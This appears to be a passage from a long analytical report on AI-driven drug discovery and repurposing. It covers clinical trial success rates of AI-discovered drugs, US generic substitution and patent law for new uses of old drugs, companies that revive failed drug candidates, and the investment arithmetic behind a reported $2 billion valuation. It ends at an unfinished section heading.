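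One success is also weak evidence without a count of the failures. *A Systematic Review on the Contribution of Artificial Intelligence* lists dozens of other drugs that AI studies suggested for Covid-19, including vitamin E and the antiparasitic ivermectin, which later failed in large randomised trials. By January 2022, ClinicalTrials.gov listed 1,720 Covid-19 drug studies, and most of those on small-molecule drugs used existing compounds, according to *Looking at COVID-19 from a Systems Biology Perspective*. In Phase 3, 4.5% of Covid-19 drug projects succeeded, compared with 35.8% for other infectious diseases.

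### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first widely cited count of results, looking at more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI. They found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their count, 21 of 24 compounds had succeeded in Phase 1 (87.5%) and 4 of 10 in Phase 2 (40%).

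The Phase 1 success rate is well above the industry's usual rate, even allowing for the small sample. The Phase 2 result is inconclusive. With only ten drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 12% or as high as 74%. If AI made no difference and each drug had the ordinary 28% chance of success, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30% of the time.

People have still drawn opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Jayatunga and colleagues compared their 40% with older industry averages and saw no advantage. PitchBook, a financial data company, also used ten completed trials, but compared 40% with a current average of 29% and saw an advantage, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* put the Phase 2 figure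 at 45%, again from limited data.

The most careful recent comparison is from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data. It compared small companies' programmes that verifiably used AI with other programmes at companies of the same size. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for the other programmes. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few had finished Phase 3 to compare.

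A good explanation for this pattern is that the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has not yet made that outcome much more predictable. The Phase 1 results may also have less flattering explanations. AI companies often work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely, an objection that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues. Many of the results in the 2024 count also came from the companies themselves.

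Jayatunga and colleagues defined "AI-discovered" broadly, to include molecules that AI designed, drugs aimed at targets that AI found, and old drugs for which AI suggested a new use. An old drug with a known safety record should pass Phase 1 easily, so including such drugs may have raised the Phase 1 success rate.

AI's one fairly well-supported advantage is in Phase 1, which an approved drug can often skip. A company that revives old drugs therefore needs AI to improve results in Phase 2, where the evidence that it helps is weakest.

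There have also been clear failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug Verge Genomics found with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists other failures, including that of BenevolentAI's own lead drug, after which the company cut staff.

Among failed drugs, Recursion's REC-994 was found in the way most similar to the plan described for Wang's company. Recursion tested known compounds on diseased cells and used AI to analyse images of the results. REC-994, an old laboratory chemical, looked promising for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. Patients tolerated it in Phase 2, and early scans at the higher dose were encouraging. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

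### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were at an early stage, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Two are much further along in development than the rest.

Rentosertib, from Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine, is the stronger example of AI discovery. Insilico says AI both picked its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs.

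Its Phase 2a trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China, as *Redefining drug discovery* reports. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 ml on placebo. The difference is promising because lung capacity normally only declines in this disease. But the highest-dose group had just 18 patients and the placebo group 17, and the margins of error overlapped.

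The Phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. Insilico began dosing patients in September 2026 and will follow 320 people at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The trial should finish at the end of 2029.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, is closer to approval. Takeda reports that in two Phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and 30% to 32% on apremilast, an older pill. In June 2026 it also beat a newer rival, Sotyktu. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis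 trial*.

These results are excellent, but how much credit AI deserves is debatable. Nimbus designed the drug with Schrödinger software that simulates the physics of molecules, combined with machine learning. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, said "we weren't calling it AI" at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. The target was not new, since Sotyktu acts on the same protein. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better drug for a known target, but finding the right target or disease is a different skill.

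Zasocitinib illustrates how little efficacy evidence carries over from one disease to another. Takeda has data on the drug from nearly 3,000 psoriasis patients, yet it is running separate trials in psoriatic arthritis, Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis and two other skin diseases.

### Has a regulator approved an AI-discovered drug?

No AI-discovered drug appears to have been approved, at least in the United States and Europe, if "AI-discovered" means that AI found the target or designed the molecule. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website, reported no such approval as of 25 November 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, checked a week earlier, reported none in the United States. Neither source is strong, but a first approval would have been big news. The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

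Jayatunga and colleagues also applied the term to old drugs for which AI suggested a new use, which is the more relevant definition for a repurposing company. Under that definition, baricitinib has a good claim to be the first. It was approved for Covid-19 in 2022, under unusually favourable conditions.

### Are trials the harder problem?

The Next Web reported that Noam Solomon of Immunai, commenting on Anthropic's drug programme, called trials a harder problem than discovery. He has some commercial interest in this view because Immunai sells drug companies immune-system analyses to help them plan trials.

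The success rates still support him. Even if every AI-designed molecule passed Phase 1, about six in seven would still fail if later success rates stayed the same. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off discovery but cannot bypass safety trials in people, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told a Shanghai conference that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

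The best reply is that many trials fail because of choices made before they began. The Hindustan Times article argues that most failed drugs attach to their targets well, but the targets don't matter enough in the disease. If AI helped companies choose the drug, the disease and the patients better, more trials would succeed, and discovery and trials would no longer be such separate problems.

There is decent evidence that these choices matter. Minikel and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market if human genetics linked its target to the disease. Radiprodil's second attempt relies on this kind of link. Wong, Siah and Lo found in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018) that trials were more likely to succeed when they selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a mutation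 or a protein in the blood. The ACTT-2 results also show why patient selection matters, since baricitinib shortened recovery by one day overall but by eight days in one group of very sick patients.

Better choices would be valuable even if far from perfect. If the Phase 2 success rate rose from 28% to 40%, an old drug's chance of approval would rise from 14% to 20%. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI could bring a roughly similar gain within a decade, raising the share of drugs that win approval after entering trials from 8% to 12%.

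AI may also shorten a drug's trial programme. Sanofi says an AI-based approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which saved at least a year. A shorter programme does not make the drug more likely to work.

So the reply to Solomon is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that AI makes these choices better than experienced people with the same genetic and patient data. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, acknowledges that AI-developed drugs have not yet had a higher success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials. The evidence on choosing diseases is especially thin, because most programmes in IQVIA's comparison used AI to design molecules and only a small share used it to decide which disease or patients to treat.

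Distinguishing a true Phase 2 success rate of 40% from the usual 28% with reasonable confidence will take a long time, because it requires results from about 115 drugs. A company with five or ten drugs could not show such a difference from its own record, so investors and regulators would have to judge the company by how each drug did in its trials.

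## How can an old or failed drug earn money?

A company that wins approval for a new use of an old drug may not get the sales. Once a drug's patents expire, other manufacturers can sell generics, which contain the same active ingredient and usually cost far less. Suppose a company spends $100 million to show that a generic blood-pressure pill also treats a lung disease. Doctors can then prescribe the cheap pill that pharmacies already stock. Patients benefit, but most of the money goes to manufacturers that didn't pay for the trials.

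### Why pharmacies supply the cheap version

In the United States, this is very hard to prevent. Doctors may prescribe a generic for any disease, and pharmacists often can't tell what a prescription is for (Crouch, *Label-Plus Liability*, 2025). Every state allows or requires pharmacists to replace a brand-name drug with an equivalent generic, even if the generic's label doesn't mention the patient's disease. Insurers also encourage or require the cheaper version, according to Crouch's *Label-Plus Infringement* (2025).

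The company can patent the new use, but the patent protects it less than one might expect. For example, Amarin makes a drug called Vascepa from fish oil. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2019 the FDA also approved it to reduce the risk of heart attacks and similar events in certain patients on statins. Amarin lost its patents on the first use in court but still had patents on the second, which made up most of its sales.

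Another drugmaker, Hikma, then launched a generic with a "skinny label", which leaves out any use still under patent. Hikma's label listed only the triglyceride use. Doctors could still prescribe the generic to heart patients, and its much lower price gave them good reason to.

Technically, doctors who prescribe a drug for a patented use and patients who take it for that use infringe the patent. Drug companies almost never sue them, as Mondaq's *Skinny Labels And Induced Infringement* points out. Instead, they sue the generic manufacturer for encouraging the infringement. Amarin argued that Hikma had encouraged infringement through its label, patient leaflet, website and press releases.

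The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Amarin's case on 4 June 2026. The law required Hikma to copy the rest of Amarin's label, and the court did not treat Hikma's silence about the heart use as encouragement of that use, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Hands Generics a Unanimous Win on Skinny Labels* (2026). A patent owner can still win if a generic manufacturer clearly promotes the protected use, but a careful manufacturer doesn't need to. A patent on a new use therefore mainly stops competitors from advertising that use.

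### Other protections and their limits

US law has an approval route for changes to existing drugs, called 505(b)(2) after its section number. An applicant can rely partly on studies it did not run, including the evidence behind the FDA's earlier approval of the same ingredient. It must still provide new evidence on whatever has changed, such as the dose or the disease. This route saves money and time, but it does not keep competitors out.

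Exclusivity is a period in which the FDA may not approve certain competing products, whether or not the drug has a patent. A company gets three years of it if the approval depended on new clinical trials that the company ran or paid for. During that time, the FDA can't approve a generic for the new use, but generics approved for the old use stay on the market, and pharmacies can keep supplying them.

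Orphan-drug exclusivity lasts seven years and is meant for rare diseases, usually those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The company can also claim a tax credit for part of its trial costs. But this exclusivity, too, covers only the protected use, so if a cheap version of the same pill already exists, doctors can prescribe that instead.

Changing the product itself can work better. Pharmacists can normally substitute a generic only if it has the same strength and form as the prescribed drug. In 2023, for example, the FDA approved a 0.5 mg tablet of colchicine, an old gout medicine, for preventing heart attacks and strokes. The generic gout tablet contains 0.6 mg, so a pharmacist can't automatically substitute it. But a doctor can still prescribe the 0.6 mg tablet, and an insurer may press for it. A new form is worth more when patients can't get the same effect from the old one, as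 when a company turns a pill into an inhaled medicine that delivers much more of the drug to the lungs.

An approved drug that is still under patent has no cheap copies, so its owner can profit from new uses. But the owner already has the data and the trial staff, and may prefer to develop the new use itself. A start-up that found the use would need the owner's permission or have to settle for a fee.

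AI may also make new uses harder to patent. To be patented, a use must be new and not obvious, and researchers now publish long lists of predicted uses, as Huang and colleagues did with TxGNN. A prediction alone may not block a patent, but a competitor could cite it when challenging one.

### Why a failed candidate is easier to protect

A drug that never reached the market has no generics. If the FDA has never approved its active ingredient, the drug qualifies for five years of exclusivity as a new chemical entity. During most of that time, generic manufacturers cannot apply to copy it. The exclusivity protects the whole drug, so a doctor who wants to prescribe it has no cheaper version to choose.

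A patent on a new use is also much stronger when that use is the drug's only approved one, because a generic manufacturer that leaves it off the label has no other use to list. Hikma could use a skinny label because Vascepa had an older use without a valid patent.

The patent on the molecule itself may help less. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin. If a candidate spent eight years in development and ten on a shelf, its patent has two years left, less time than the new trials would take. An owner can sometimes extend the patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials and review, but only if it is still in force when the FDA approves the drug. A buyer may therefore prefer a recent failure to an old one, even when the science is equally good.

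### A worked example

The numbers in this comparison are invented but fairly realistic. One company tests a generic pill for a new disease, and another licenses a failed candidate for the same disease. For each, a Phase 2 trial costs $20 million and a Phase 3 trial $100 million. Both drugs have the average chances of success given earlier, 28% in Phase 2 and about 14% for approval overall. The second company also spends $25 million on the rights, fresh supplies and missing safety studies.

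A company pays for Phase 3 only if Phase 2 succeeds, so the expected cost of the trials is $20 million + 0.28 × $100 million = $48 million.

Either drug would have sales of $400 million a year if every patient took the company's version. The generic pill has three years of exclusivity, but pharmacies fill nine out of ten prescriptions with cheap copies, so the company's sales are only $40 million a year. The failed candidate has eight years of protection and no copies. Each company keeps half of its sales revenue after paying for manufacturing, marketing and royalties, and earns nothing once protection ends.

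| | Generic pill | Licensed failed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $48 million | $73 million |
| Company's sales per year, if approved | $40 million | $400 million |
| Years of protection | 3 | 8 |
| Total profit on sales, if approved | $60 million | $1,600 million |
| Chance of approval | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Expected profit on sales | $8 million | $226 million |
| Expected gain or loss | −$40 million | +$153 million |

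The generic pill loses money even though it is cheaper to develop and just as likely to work. To break even in three years, the company would need to supply about 57% of prescriptions instead of 10%. With a new-use patent that lasted 12 years, about 14% would be enough. So a long-lasting patent can be worth having even if other suppliers fill most of the prescriptions, and a company may make money from a generic if some patients need its particular version.

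The failed candidate looks much better, but the table doesn't account for how long investors have to wait. If the profits arrive ten years from now on average and investors want a return of 12% a year, the $226 million is worth about $73 million today. That is roughly the same as the expected cost, so the project only breaks even, and it would lose money if the drug's earlier failure made it less likely than average to pass Phase 2. To do well, the company would have to choose drugs better than others do, run trials more cheaply, find bigger markets or get paid sooner. Companies that already revive drugs are trying all of these.

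### Biossil

Biossil is the closest known match to the business that TechCrunch's sources described. Anthony Mouchantaf, a former technology banker, and Alexander Mosa, a doctor, founded it in Toronto in March 2023. Its language models search for drugs that failed in trials but might work for another disease or in different circumstances, according to *OpenAI and Founders Fund back Toronto’s Biossil to find new drugs* (Hemmadi, 2026). Biossil then buys or licenses the molecule and runs new trials.

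Part of Biossil's reasoning is that some trials failed because they enrolled the wrong patients, as Patient Worthy's *Canadian Biotech Biossil Identifying Potentially Overlooked Drug Candidates* (2026) explains. Suppose a drug works well in one patient out of five and does nothing for the others. The average benefit is then only a fifth of what the patients who respond get. Detecting an effect that small takes roughly 25 times as many patients, so an ordinary trial could easily miss it. A trial that enrolled only the patients who respond could be fairly small and still succeed.

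But researchers who search old trial data for such a group may find one by chance. If a drug does nothing and they check 20 separate groups of patients, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to benefit. A language model can check far more than 20 groups, which raises that chance further. Researchers can use the old data to choose which patients to enrol in a new trial, but only that trial can show whether the pattern is real.

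Biossil has planned a trial of senicapoc, a sickle cell drug. Senicapoc had failed as a pain treatment under Johnson & Johnson, but Biossil's software found signs that it might prevent the breakdown of red blood cells, according to The Peak's *Canadian startup cashes in on big pharma's reject pile*. Biossil limits the trial to patients who have severe anaemia despite taking the standard drug, at least one complication from the loss of red blood cells, and no more than one serious pain crisis a year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Efficacy and Safety of SIL-8301 for Control of Hemolysis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Leaving out patients who suffer mainly from pain makes sense because senicapoc has already failed to treat it.

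The earlier sickle cell trial of senicapoc ended in 2007, so any patents on the molecule have probably expired. The drug could still do reasonably well commercially, because nobody sells it and sickle cell disease affects only about 100,000 Americans, few enough to qualify for orphan exclusivity.

Reports of Biossil's progress call for some caution. In April 2026 it had ten drug candidates, with two in advanced trials and three "gearing up for market approval", according to University of Toronto's *AI startup founded by U of T alumni*, which summarises a Globe and Mail article. The two advanced trials may involve drugs other than senicapoc, whose Phase 2 trial of 105 people had not begun enrolling when Biossil last updated the trial's entry in December 2025. Biossil expected the main results in November 2028, according to AI Analytics' *Efficacy and Safety of SIL-8301 for Control of Hemolysis*.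 Mouchantaf called Biossil the most advanced drug developer of the AI era, but Takeda's zasocitinib was already awaiting an FDA decision by late 2026, so the claim is hard to accept unless zasocitinib doesn't count as an AI drug.

Investors have been enthusiastic anyway. Biossil raised US$22 million in 2024 in a round led by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, and US$43 million in 2025 in a round led by Founders Fund and OpenAI. In April 2026 Mouchantaf said only that the company's valuation was in the "nine-figures", between US$100 million and US$1 billion. Nichols reports that five months later it raised another US$153 million at a valuation of US$1 billion, in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. That valuation is half the one reported for Wang's company, which has no known drugs.

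Biossil estimates that the previous owners of its ten molecules spent more than US$1 billion on them. That figure indicates how much work Biossil may not have to repeat, but it doesn't measure what the molecules are worth, because some of the money went on trials in which the drugs didn't do what their owners hoped.

Biossil already has some income from licensing rights to other drug companies in return for cash and payments that depend on later progress, according to BetaKit's *Biossil exits stealth with $70 million USD*. Mouchantaf did not disclose the amounts.

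### Formation Bio

Formation Bio, the New York company that buys stalled treatments, shows more clearly how a business like this can earn money before it has a drug on the market. In late 2022 it bought gusacitinib, a pill for inflammatory diseases that had reached the stage of Phase 3 trials for chronic hand eczema. In June 2025 it announced that it had licensed the drug to Sanofi for up to €545 million, plus royalties on any sales (Formation Bio, 2025). Sanofi planned to try the drug on a disease nobody had tested it for.

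The €545 million is a maximum that combines an upfront fee with milestone payments, which are due only if the drug reaches agreed goals. The companies did not reveal the size of the upfront fee, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi signs €545M deal to explore Formation’s JAK/SYK inhibitor in new indication*. If Sanofi drops gusacitinib early, Formation may receive only a small part of the total. Even so, Formation got some revenue about two and a half years after buying the drug, without having to win approval first.

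Formation makes similar promises when it buys drugs. In January 2026, Formation Bio (2026) announced that it had acquired most of the worldwide rights to an experimental drug for autoimmune diseases from a Chinese company. The seller gets a minority stake in the new subsidiary that holds the drug, royalties, and payments of up to $500 million. This keeps the initial cost down, but the seller takes a large share of the earnings if the drug succeeds.

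In October 2026, Formation Bio announced that its fund for buying stalled treatments had raised $600 million, mostly from institutions such as university endowments, foundations and hospitals. Spread over 10 to 15 drugs, that is $40–60 million each, probably enough for a Phase 2 trial but not for most large Phase 3 trials. The company aims to reach a major trial result within two to four years of buying each drug, then find a larger partner to help sell it.

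Owning many drugs reduces the risk of ending up with none approved. If each drug had an independent 14% chance of approval, a company with one drug would face an 86% chance of that outcome. The chance would fall to about 22% with ten drugs and 10% with 15. Formation also puts each drug in a separate company, so it can sell one without selling the rest.

Formation is also betting on cheaper trials. Ben Liu, its chief executive, argues that the contractors who run most trials profit from extra staff and site visits because they bill by the hour. *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck* (Primack, 2026) reports that he thinks AI and a central team could cut spending by 30% to 50%. Liu also says that contractors' margins account for nearly half of development costs, which seems high, and he has an interest in saying so. In the worked example, even a 30% cut in the cost of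 both trials would save about $14 million per candidate, counting the ones that fail.

### Ignota Labs

Ignota Labs takes on some of the hardest cases, drugs whose owners stopped developing them because of safety problems. It raised $6.9 million in early-stage (seed) funding to buy more of these drugs and take its first into human trials, according to SynBioBeta's *Ignota Labs Secures $6.9M to Bring ‘Dead’ Drugs Back to Life*. Ignota uses software to look for the molecular and cellular causes of a drug's toxicity, so that chemists can remove the problem.

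Ignota's first candidate blocks the enzyme PDE9A and is meant to treat metabolic disease. The company says it has resolved the safety concern and confirmed this in rodents. That is encouraging, but animal tests miss some of the harm drugs do to people. A company reviving a drug with a known safety problem can also expect regulators to look closely at that problem.

If chemists repair a drug by changing its molecule, they may be able to patent the new version for a full 20 years. But the new version is a different drug, so most of the earlier human safety data no longer applies and trials have to start again at Phase 1. If they change only the dose or the choice of patients, they can still use the data but have less to patent.

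SynBioBeta reports that 56% of drugs fail in trials because of safety. This is probably too high, since so many drugs are safe enough but ineffective. Ignota's approach could still be valuable even if safety explains only a minority of failures, because a drug that worked but caused harm has already been shown to be effective, and most candidates never are. But $6.9 million would not pay for even the Phase 2 trial in the worked example, so Ignota will need much more money or a partner.

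### Drugs that no company would fund

Some old drugs might help many people but never repay the cost of a trial. A company has almost no reason to test a generic pill if it costs a few cents, any doctor can prescribe it, and no patent will change that. In the worked example, the expected loss on such a pill was $40 million.

Every Cure, the nonprofit that ranks approved drugs against all diseases, exists largely for these cases. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum is a doctor whose rare disease went into remission after he tried sirolimus, an old drug for transplant patients. Donors and the US government pay for the work, so it does not need to earn the money back from sales.

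Generic substitution ruins the business case for a company but helps a nonprofit. If a trial succeeds, doctors can prescribe the cheap generic straight away, possibly without anyone applying for a new approval. Without that approval, adoption can still be slow, because some insurers will not pay for unlisted uses and no sales team tells doctors about the evidence. A nonprofit also has to fund each trial, and a good Phase 3 trial may cost more than donors are willing to give. It can keep costs down by choosing diseases where a small trial would give a clear result.

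### When an old drug brings in money sooner

Of the two kinds of drug that TechCrunch's sources mentioned, failed candidates are the better business for Wang's company, though they carry more scientific risk. An approved drug with cheap copies is more likely to be safe, but other manufacturers would probably take most of the sales. Developing one makes commercial sense only if patients need a new dose or form that generics can't easily replace. No one sells copies of a failed candidate, and the company can own the rights to it.

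The Next Web's argument that old drugs bring in revenue faster is therefore only partly right. The approved drugs that can skip the most safety work often have the weakest protection. Failed candidates have better protection, but they may need new safety studies, fresh supplies and a Phase 2 trial that takes years. If the senicapoc trial stays on schedule, Biossil will have its main Phase 2 results more than five and a half years after its founding, and a Phase 3 trial would probably still follow.

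A company could earn money sooner if it bought a drug with good safety data at the right dose, chose a disease in which a trial can show a benefit within weeks or months, and sold the rights after Phase 2. Gusacitinib shows that a sale can come fairly early. But the buyer would take much of the later profit and would pay well only for convincing data.

Wang's company could avoid trials by selling its predictions or software to drugmakers. This would bring in money sooner and cost far less, but probably earn less in the long run. The Hindustan Times article notes that much of the value tends to go to the companies that run trials and sell medicines, even when someone else's technology works. To keep more of the value from a revived drug, Wang's company would have to buy the rights and pay for at least the next trial. Some of the reported $200 million could go towards that.

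## What does a $2 billion valuation assume?

Wang disputes both reported figures, the $200 million investment and the $2 billion valuation, and nobody has announced a completed deal. The figures are still useful for working out how large his company would have to become for investors to do well at that price.

### What investors would need

The reported $200 million would buy 10% of the company if the $2 billion valuation is post-money, or about 9.1% if it is pre-money. Either stake would probably shrink, because a company that pays for trials needs far more than $200 million and usually raises the rest by issuing new shares, which dilutes earlier investors. If new investors bought 20% of the company in each of three later rounds, a 10% stake would fall to about 5% (10% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

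As an illustration, suppose later rounds halve a 10% stake:

| Return on $200 million | Value of the 5% stake | Company value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Threefold | $600 million | $12 billion |
| Tenfold | $2 billion | $40 billion |

If the $2 billion is pre-money, each company value needs to be 10% higher.

The company would therefore have to double in value before the investors got their money back. A threefold return over ten years is only about 12% a year, the return assumed in the earlier example of a failed drug. A tenfold return over the same period is about 26% a year.

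The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how confident investors would have to be. Suppose that in ten years the company is worth either $40 billion or nothing. To earn 12% a year on average, investors would need about a 31% chance of the $40 billion. If the best possible outcome were $12 billion, they would earn slightly less than 12% a year even if that outcome were certain.

Real investments are usually a bit safer than this because start-up investors normally get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. If Wang's company sold for $500 million before any later rounds, a 10% stake would be worth $50 million, but ordinary preferred shares would return the full $200 million invested. This protection is one reason investors may accept a high headline valuation. The July coverage did not mention any such terms.

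### How a few successes pay for many failures

Venture funds expect most of their companies to disappoint. A fund might put $20 million into each of ten companies. If six fail completely, three return the original money and one returns ten times as much, the fund gets back $260 million, or 1.3 times what it invested, which is a poor result after ten years. To triple the fund's money, the one success would have to return 27 times the $20 million invested in it.

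A 27-fold return would be very hard to achieve from a starting valuation of $2 billion. With the same dilution, the company would have to become worth $108 billion, the size of a major drugmaker. At a starting valuation of $100 million, it would have to reach only $5.4 billion. Anyone who invests at $2 billion must therefore expect either an enormous company or a risk of failure much lower than six in ten.

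### How many drugs that would take

In the earlier invented example, a revived drug that won approval earned $1.6 billion in total. A company would need seven or eight such drugs to earn $12 billion, even ignoring the years of waiting. If each candidate had a 14% chance of approval, the company would have to start with about 53, at an expected cost of nearly $4 billion. The reported $200 million would pay for fewer than three candidates.

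Better predictions would help, but perhaps not enough. If AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 28% to 40%, the company would still need about 37 candidates.

So $2 billion looks far too high for a plan to revive a handful of average drugs. It makes more sense if investors expect one exceptional drug, or models that many drug companies would pay to use. In 2022, Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for one such drug, Nimbus's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, and up to $2 billion more if it sells well. But a $4 billion sale would only give investors in Wang's company their money back, and Nimbus reached its deal 13 years after it was founded.

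### What investors have paid for similar companies

Several other young companies in AI and biology raised money in 2026, although some of them are only loosely comparable.

| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's company | July (talks) | About $200 million, disputed | $2 billion, disputed | 10% | No public product |
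| Mirendil, first round | June | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% | No product |
| Chai Discovery | July | $400 million | $3.8 billion | 10.5% | Drug companies use its models; no drugs of its own |
| Astromech | August | $20 million | $3.8 billion | 0.5% | One test on past data and a map of 46 genes |
| Warp Sciences | October | $215 million | $865 million | 25% | Building its laboratory |
| Mirendil, second round | November | $1 billion | Undisclosed; $5 billion in earlier talks | 20% at $5 billion | One published training result; a product in private testing |
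| Isomorphic Labs | November | $5 billion | Undisclosed; about $50 billion reported | 10% at $50 billion | More than 20 drug programmes, none known to be in human trials |

Astromech's valuation is the weakest guide to what a company is worth. Astromech, founded by Ben Lamm and George Church, who also run Colossal Biosciences, uses genetic data from living and extinct species to predict how living things will change. *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has raised only $60 million in total. The latest investors paid $20 million for about half a percent of the company, so the $3.8 billion figure is based on a very small investment. Investors who bought 10% of Wang's company for $200 million would be risking ten times as much money on their estimate.

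Chai Discovery has the same valuation and much better evidence for it. Its AI models design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can work as medicines. It lists Eli Lilly and Pfizer among its users and OpenAI among its investors. Its valuation was $1.3 billion in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI-Backed Chai Discovery Lands $130M to Accelerate AI Molecule Design* (2025), and almost tripled in the next seven months.

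Chai's models had improved in the meantime, and more drugmakers had signed up. Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models* reports that 16% of an earlier model's antibody designs attached to their targets in a test, which Chai considers a 100-fold improvement on older computational methods. The drugmaker GSK then chose a set of targets, and Chai supplied designs that GSK made and tested in its own laboratory. GSK found working designs for every target, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板*. That is more convincing than a company's tests of its own product, and in October GSK became Chai's sixth drug-company partner.

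Chai has about 40 employees and no drugs in development. It earns money by licensing its models and building custom ones. Drug companies have traditionally paid little for software and much more for a share in a promising drug. Chai's chief executive, Joshua Meier, thinks AI now creates enough value to change this. If he is right, Wang's company could justify a high valuation without owning any drugs, but it would have to compete with Chai for customers.

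Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, announced its $5 billion round on 17 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). That round, $2.1 billion in May and an earlier $600 million bring its total to $7.7 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The company did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had put it at about $50 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026).

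That is more than the $40 billion Wang's company would have to be worth for its investors to make ten times their money, and Isomorphic had not announced any human trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, but in November he wouldn't give a new date. Even so, he went from wanting to produce dozens of drugs a year, as Lichtenberg reported in January, to talking about hundreds by November.

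Isomorphic's reported price suggests that investors in Wang's company could see large gains on paper years before a drug worked, though they would have to find a buyer at the higher price to turn those gains into cash. Isomorphic is not a typical start-up, however. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company has Alphabet's money and several large drug companies as partners.

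### Mirendil and the value of a team

Mirendil is the best comparison for the price of a research team without a product, although it isn't a drug company. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to found it. They want to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher, such as designing experiments and training models. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) gives the example of a university biology laboratory that could use this AI to build a model of drug targets without hiring machine-learning specialists.

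Mirendil's funding history is a modest reason to take the July figures for Wang's company seriously despite his objection, because reports of Mirendil's funding talks were close to what it raised. The Information reported that the founders were discussing raising $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, and they raised $200 million at that valuation. In September, reports put the next round at up to $1 billion, and Mirendil raised the full $1 billion. It announced the deal on 12 November, according to AiSeek's *Mirendil Raises $1B in Series A to Expand Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Mirendil is only one company, though, and talks that collapse may never make the news.

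The valuation under discussion for Mirendil in September was $5 billion, including $1 billion in new investment. That leaves $4 billion for the existing company, about four times its earlier $1 billion valuation if that figure also included new investment. Inc. Russia, a business news site, wrote that Mirendil's value had grown fivefold in three months, but that counts the new cash as growth. Mirendil hasn't published a final valuation, so it could differ.

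In between, Mirendil published one notable result. A single researcher working with AI agents trained a new model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) notes that much of the public case for the second round rests on this experiment. An AI research company can produce evidence like that within months, much faster than a drug company can finish a Phase 2 trial.

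### Warp Sciences

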